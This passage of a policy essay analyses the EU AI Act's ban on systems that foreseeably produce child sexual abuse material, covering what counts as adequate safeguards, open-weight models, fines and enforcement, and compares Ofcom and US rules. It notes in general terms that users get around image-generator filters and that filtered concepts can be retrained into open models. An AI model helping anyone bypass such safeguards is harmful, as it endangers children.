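A provider, meaning a company that develops a system and offers it to others, can break the ban by offering either a system intended to produce CSAM or a general system that foreseeably produces CSAM and lacks adequate safeguards.

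Intention is the simpler case. The AI Act judges a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A website that advertises the production of abuse imagery would clearly be unlawful, whatever safeguards it had. An operator could hide its purpose by calling the site a general art tool, but a regulator could then argue that the site lacks adequate safeguards, without having to prove what the operator intended.

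### When a general-purpose generator breaks the ban

For a system with a lawful purpose, a regulator has to show that CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", that producing it requires no significant technical modification, and that the safeguards are inadequate.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest of these to establish. A regulator could argue that a model able to draw both children and sexual images of adults can probably combine the two. The regulator could also cite the company's own risk assessments or earlier complaints. After the Grok case, the provider of a realistic image editor would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected this kind of misuse.

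"Reproducible" is harder to define. It presumably excludes a result that nobody can repeat, but the regulation doesn't specify how often the result has to recur. If a request produces a banned image once in 200 attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times has a 95% chance of seeing none, while a user who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one. That rate could reasonably count as reproducible, because offenders can be patient, but a court might require a higher one.

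The best evidence that safeguards work would come from the operator's records or from a direct test. The European Union recognises red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, as a legitimate reason to produce the material when assessing compliance with the ban. But this protects testers only where national law gives them a defence. In a country without one, a company has to show that its safeguards work even though the most direct test is a crime.

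The condition about technical modification matters much more for open-weight models than for hosted services, because rewording a request to a hosted service doesn't modify the system. Training a downloaded model on new images presumably counts as a significant modification, and switching off an optional filter presumably doesn't. The regulation doesn't define the term, so many cases between those two are open to dispute.

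The German journalist Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the result as if it were a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, had warned against holding open-source developers responsible for every conceivable misuse by others. It feared this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

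The rule on modification deals with much of that concern, but it leaves a gap. Creţu and colleagues found that someone with a model's parameters can train a filtered concept back in. If that training counts as a significant modification, a developer could comply with the ban by using a filter that a determined offender can undo.

A developer that publishes only a model's parameters might also argue that it hasn't released an AI "system", because the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which needs further parts, such as a user interface. However, the Act's preamble mentions open-source releases in discussing how providers should correct misuse, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to cover at least some of these releases.

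### What counts as adequate

Under Article 5(1a), a provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" the banned output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

Recital 12, part of the preamble, gives examples of suitable safeguards but doesn't make any one of them compulsory. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These are largely the measures that careful hosted services already use.

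It does give a two-part test of adequacy. The safeguards must match the state of the art, and they must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of CSAM, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Copying the industry leaders is therefore not enough if their safeguards don't work well. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's blocks on sexual requests as existing safeguards, but adds that users can get around them.

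The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is a weaker standard than the article's "reliably prevent". A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so the stricter standard still applies. Even so, the two passages together suggest that the law allows for some failures, and that its requirement is closer to making abuse imagery very hard to obtain than to making it impossible.

The word "demonstrably" may have the most practical effect, because it suggests that a company needs evidence. A regulator would want to see tests like OpenAI's unpublished evaluations involving minors. A company that had tested only adult sexual content would have a weaker case. The ban doesn't require companies to publish their evidence, so the public may learn little of what regulators are shown.

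The duty to correct misuse continues after launch. The recital suggests that providers of hosted services could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Under the new rule, a regulator could ask whether the launch safeguards were adequate and whether a delay like the 16 days before X restricted Grok in January was acceptable. For open-source releases, the recital calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system.

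The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the guidelines explain how the new prohibitions apply and add to its existing guidance on banned AI practices. The final version may differ, and Commission guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company's legal position depends on the wording of the regulation.

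### Is the standard too vague?

Article 5 uses the terms "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant", but sets no miss rate or required number of tests. A developer could spend heavily on safeguards and still not know whether it complies. Cautious companies may respond by blocking a lot of lawful material, such as medical images or ordinary family photographs. This uncertainty threatens small developers most, because they can't afford long legal disputes.

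Vagueness can also help a careless company, which can argue that its safeguards were reasonable for its size or no worse than its competitors'. Companies publish so little about how well their safeguards against CSAM work that nobody can easily check the comparison or identify the "state of the art".

The argument for tying the duty to the state of the art is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. A list written before image generators became common might have required little beyond hash matching, which can't recognise new images. Companies could then install everything on the list and stop there, even after offenders had found ways around it. A state-of-the-art standard rises as safeguards improve, without a new law each time.

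That is a good reason not to list methods, but it doesn't justify leaving out any measure of results. Regulators could let companies choose their safeguards and still specify how to test them, what failure rate is too high and how quickly a company must fix a known fault. They could revise those figures every year or two. The main obstacle is that testers need legal permission to run the tests, so for now regulators may have to accept proxy tests and company records instead.

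### Fines and enforcement

Article 99(3) of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI governance, notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that the higher of the two applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million.

For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) applies the lower figure. A site with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, even if its owners had built it for abuse. An order to withdraw from the market or a criminal prosecution may be a bigger threat to such a site than the fine.

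Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes national authorities as the main enforcers. In Germany that is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which Köver reports has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work. But the amended Act makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for the providers of two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed, which probably includes ChatGPT's image generator. The second is systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

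The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works, and it can bring in outside experts. These powers could produce much better evidence than outsiders have now. A national authority would usually oversee a small website built on another company's model. That authority may have trouble finding the operator, and even more trouble collecting a fine from one outside the EU.

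Blocking the ways people reach such sites may do more good. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop the spread of "nudification" apps. Regulators can use the act to put pressure on an app store even when they can't act against the app's maker.

### Ofcom's rules on shared images

Britain's newest rules apply later, when someone shares an image. On 16 November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger requirements for sites and apps. According to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026), large platforms would have to look for CSAM that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, but only in publicly shared content. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves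 them.

According to the IWF, platforms will need classifiers to find new images, alongside the hash matching that Ofcom is extending to more services, including pornography sites. Ofcom told companies it had "a high degree of confidence" in detection tools for CSAM images. Yet OpenAI's new classifier missed nearly four in ten abuse images for one demographic group. Such a classifier is still far better than having no way to find new images, but platforms that use one will miss many.

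The rules would probably have applied to the images Grok posted publicly on X, but not to images that someone made in a private app and never shared. Ofcom also says it has no power under the Online Safety Act to make companies scan people's own devices, so the rules offer no way to find images that someone makes and keeps at home.

Platforms of every size that host users' content must also permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children. Martin reports that Ofcom will allow exceptions for victims and perhaps for people who promptly report unwanted images. The exceptions are needed because someone could send CSAM to another user to get them into trouble.

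The EU has no equivalent duty to look for new images. INHOPE reports that a temporary law lets online services search for CSAM voluntarily until April 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent one.

### American duties

American federal law mainly requires companies to report known CSAM to NCMEC. Since 2024, they have also had to keep the related material for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The statute expressly doesn't require companies to search for CSAM.

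The law does not require companies to search users' files because the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. If the government ordered these searches, courts might treat the companies as government agents and throw out the evidence. Voluntary searches avoid that problem, but a company can then reduce its legal duties by searching less.

Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, or from someone acting for them. This covers AI-generated images of real children but not of invented ones, because no such person exists to make the request.

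By the end of 2025, Congress hadn't passed a general law requiring image generators to have safeguards against CSAM. Federal criminal law can apply to a developer who knowingly produces or distributes the material, but it is hard to prove that the maker of a general-purpose product did so knowingly. Some states go further. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, so it doesn't cover most systems that have another use. Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer-protection law instead in their lawsuits over Grok, so any safeguard standards that result will develop case by case.

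| Rule | Main duty | Does it require safeguards on general-purpose generators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(bb) | Don't offer systems that foreseeably produce CSAM without adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Ofcom's November 2026 rules | Find new CSAM in public posts and ban adults who share it | No |
| US federal reporting law | Report apparent CSAM once aware of it | No |
| US Take It Down Act | Remove intimate images of real people on request | No |
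| Texas AI law | Don't develop or distribute systems solely to produce CSAM | No |

### A lawful service can still produce abuse images

Kitson reports that Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said "now we are stopping it at source". The ban does address the source, but it requires general-purpose systems to have adequate safeguards, not to be completely free of abuse images.

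A service that complies with the law may still produce more abuse images than one that breaks it. In a hypothetical case, a large service receives 500,000 requests for banned images in a year and its safeguards miss one in 1,000, so it produces 500 abuse images. A small site with no safeguards receives 200 such requests and produces 200 images. The large service may well comply with the law, while the small site almost certainly breaks it. Regulators would be right to treat the small site as worse, because it produces an image for anyone who asks, but the large service's compliance does not reduce the harm to children shown in its images.

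If the small site closes and its users move to a foreign site or run a model themselves, the number of abuse images may hardly change, even though every company within the regulators' reach then complies. The ban also doesn't affect images already in circulation, which hotlines and platforms still have to find and remove.
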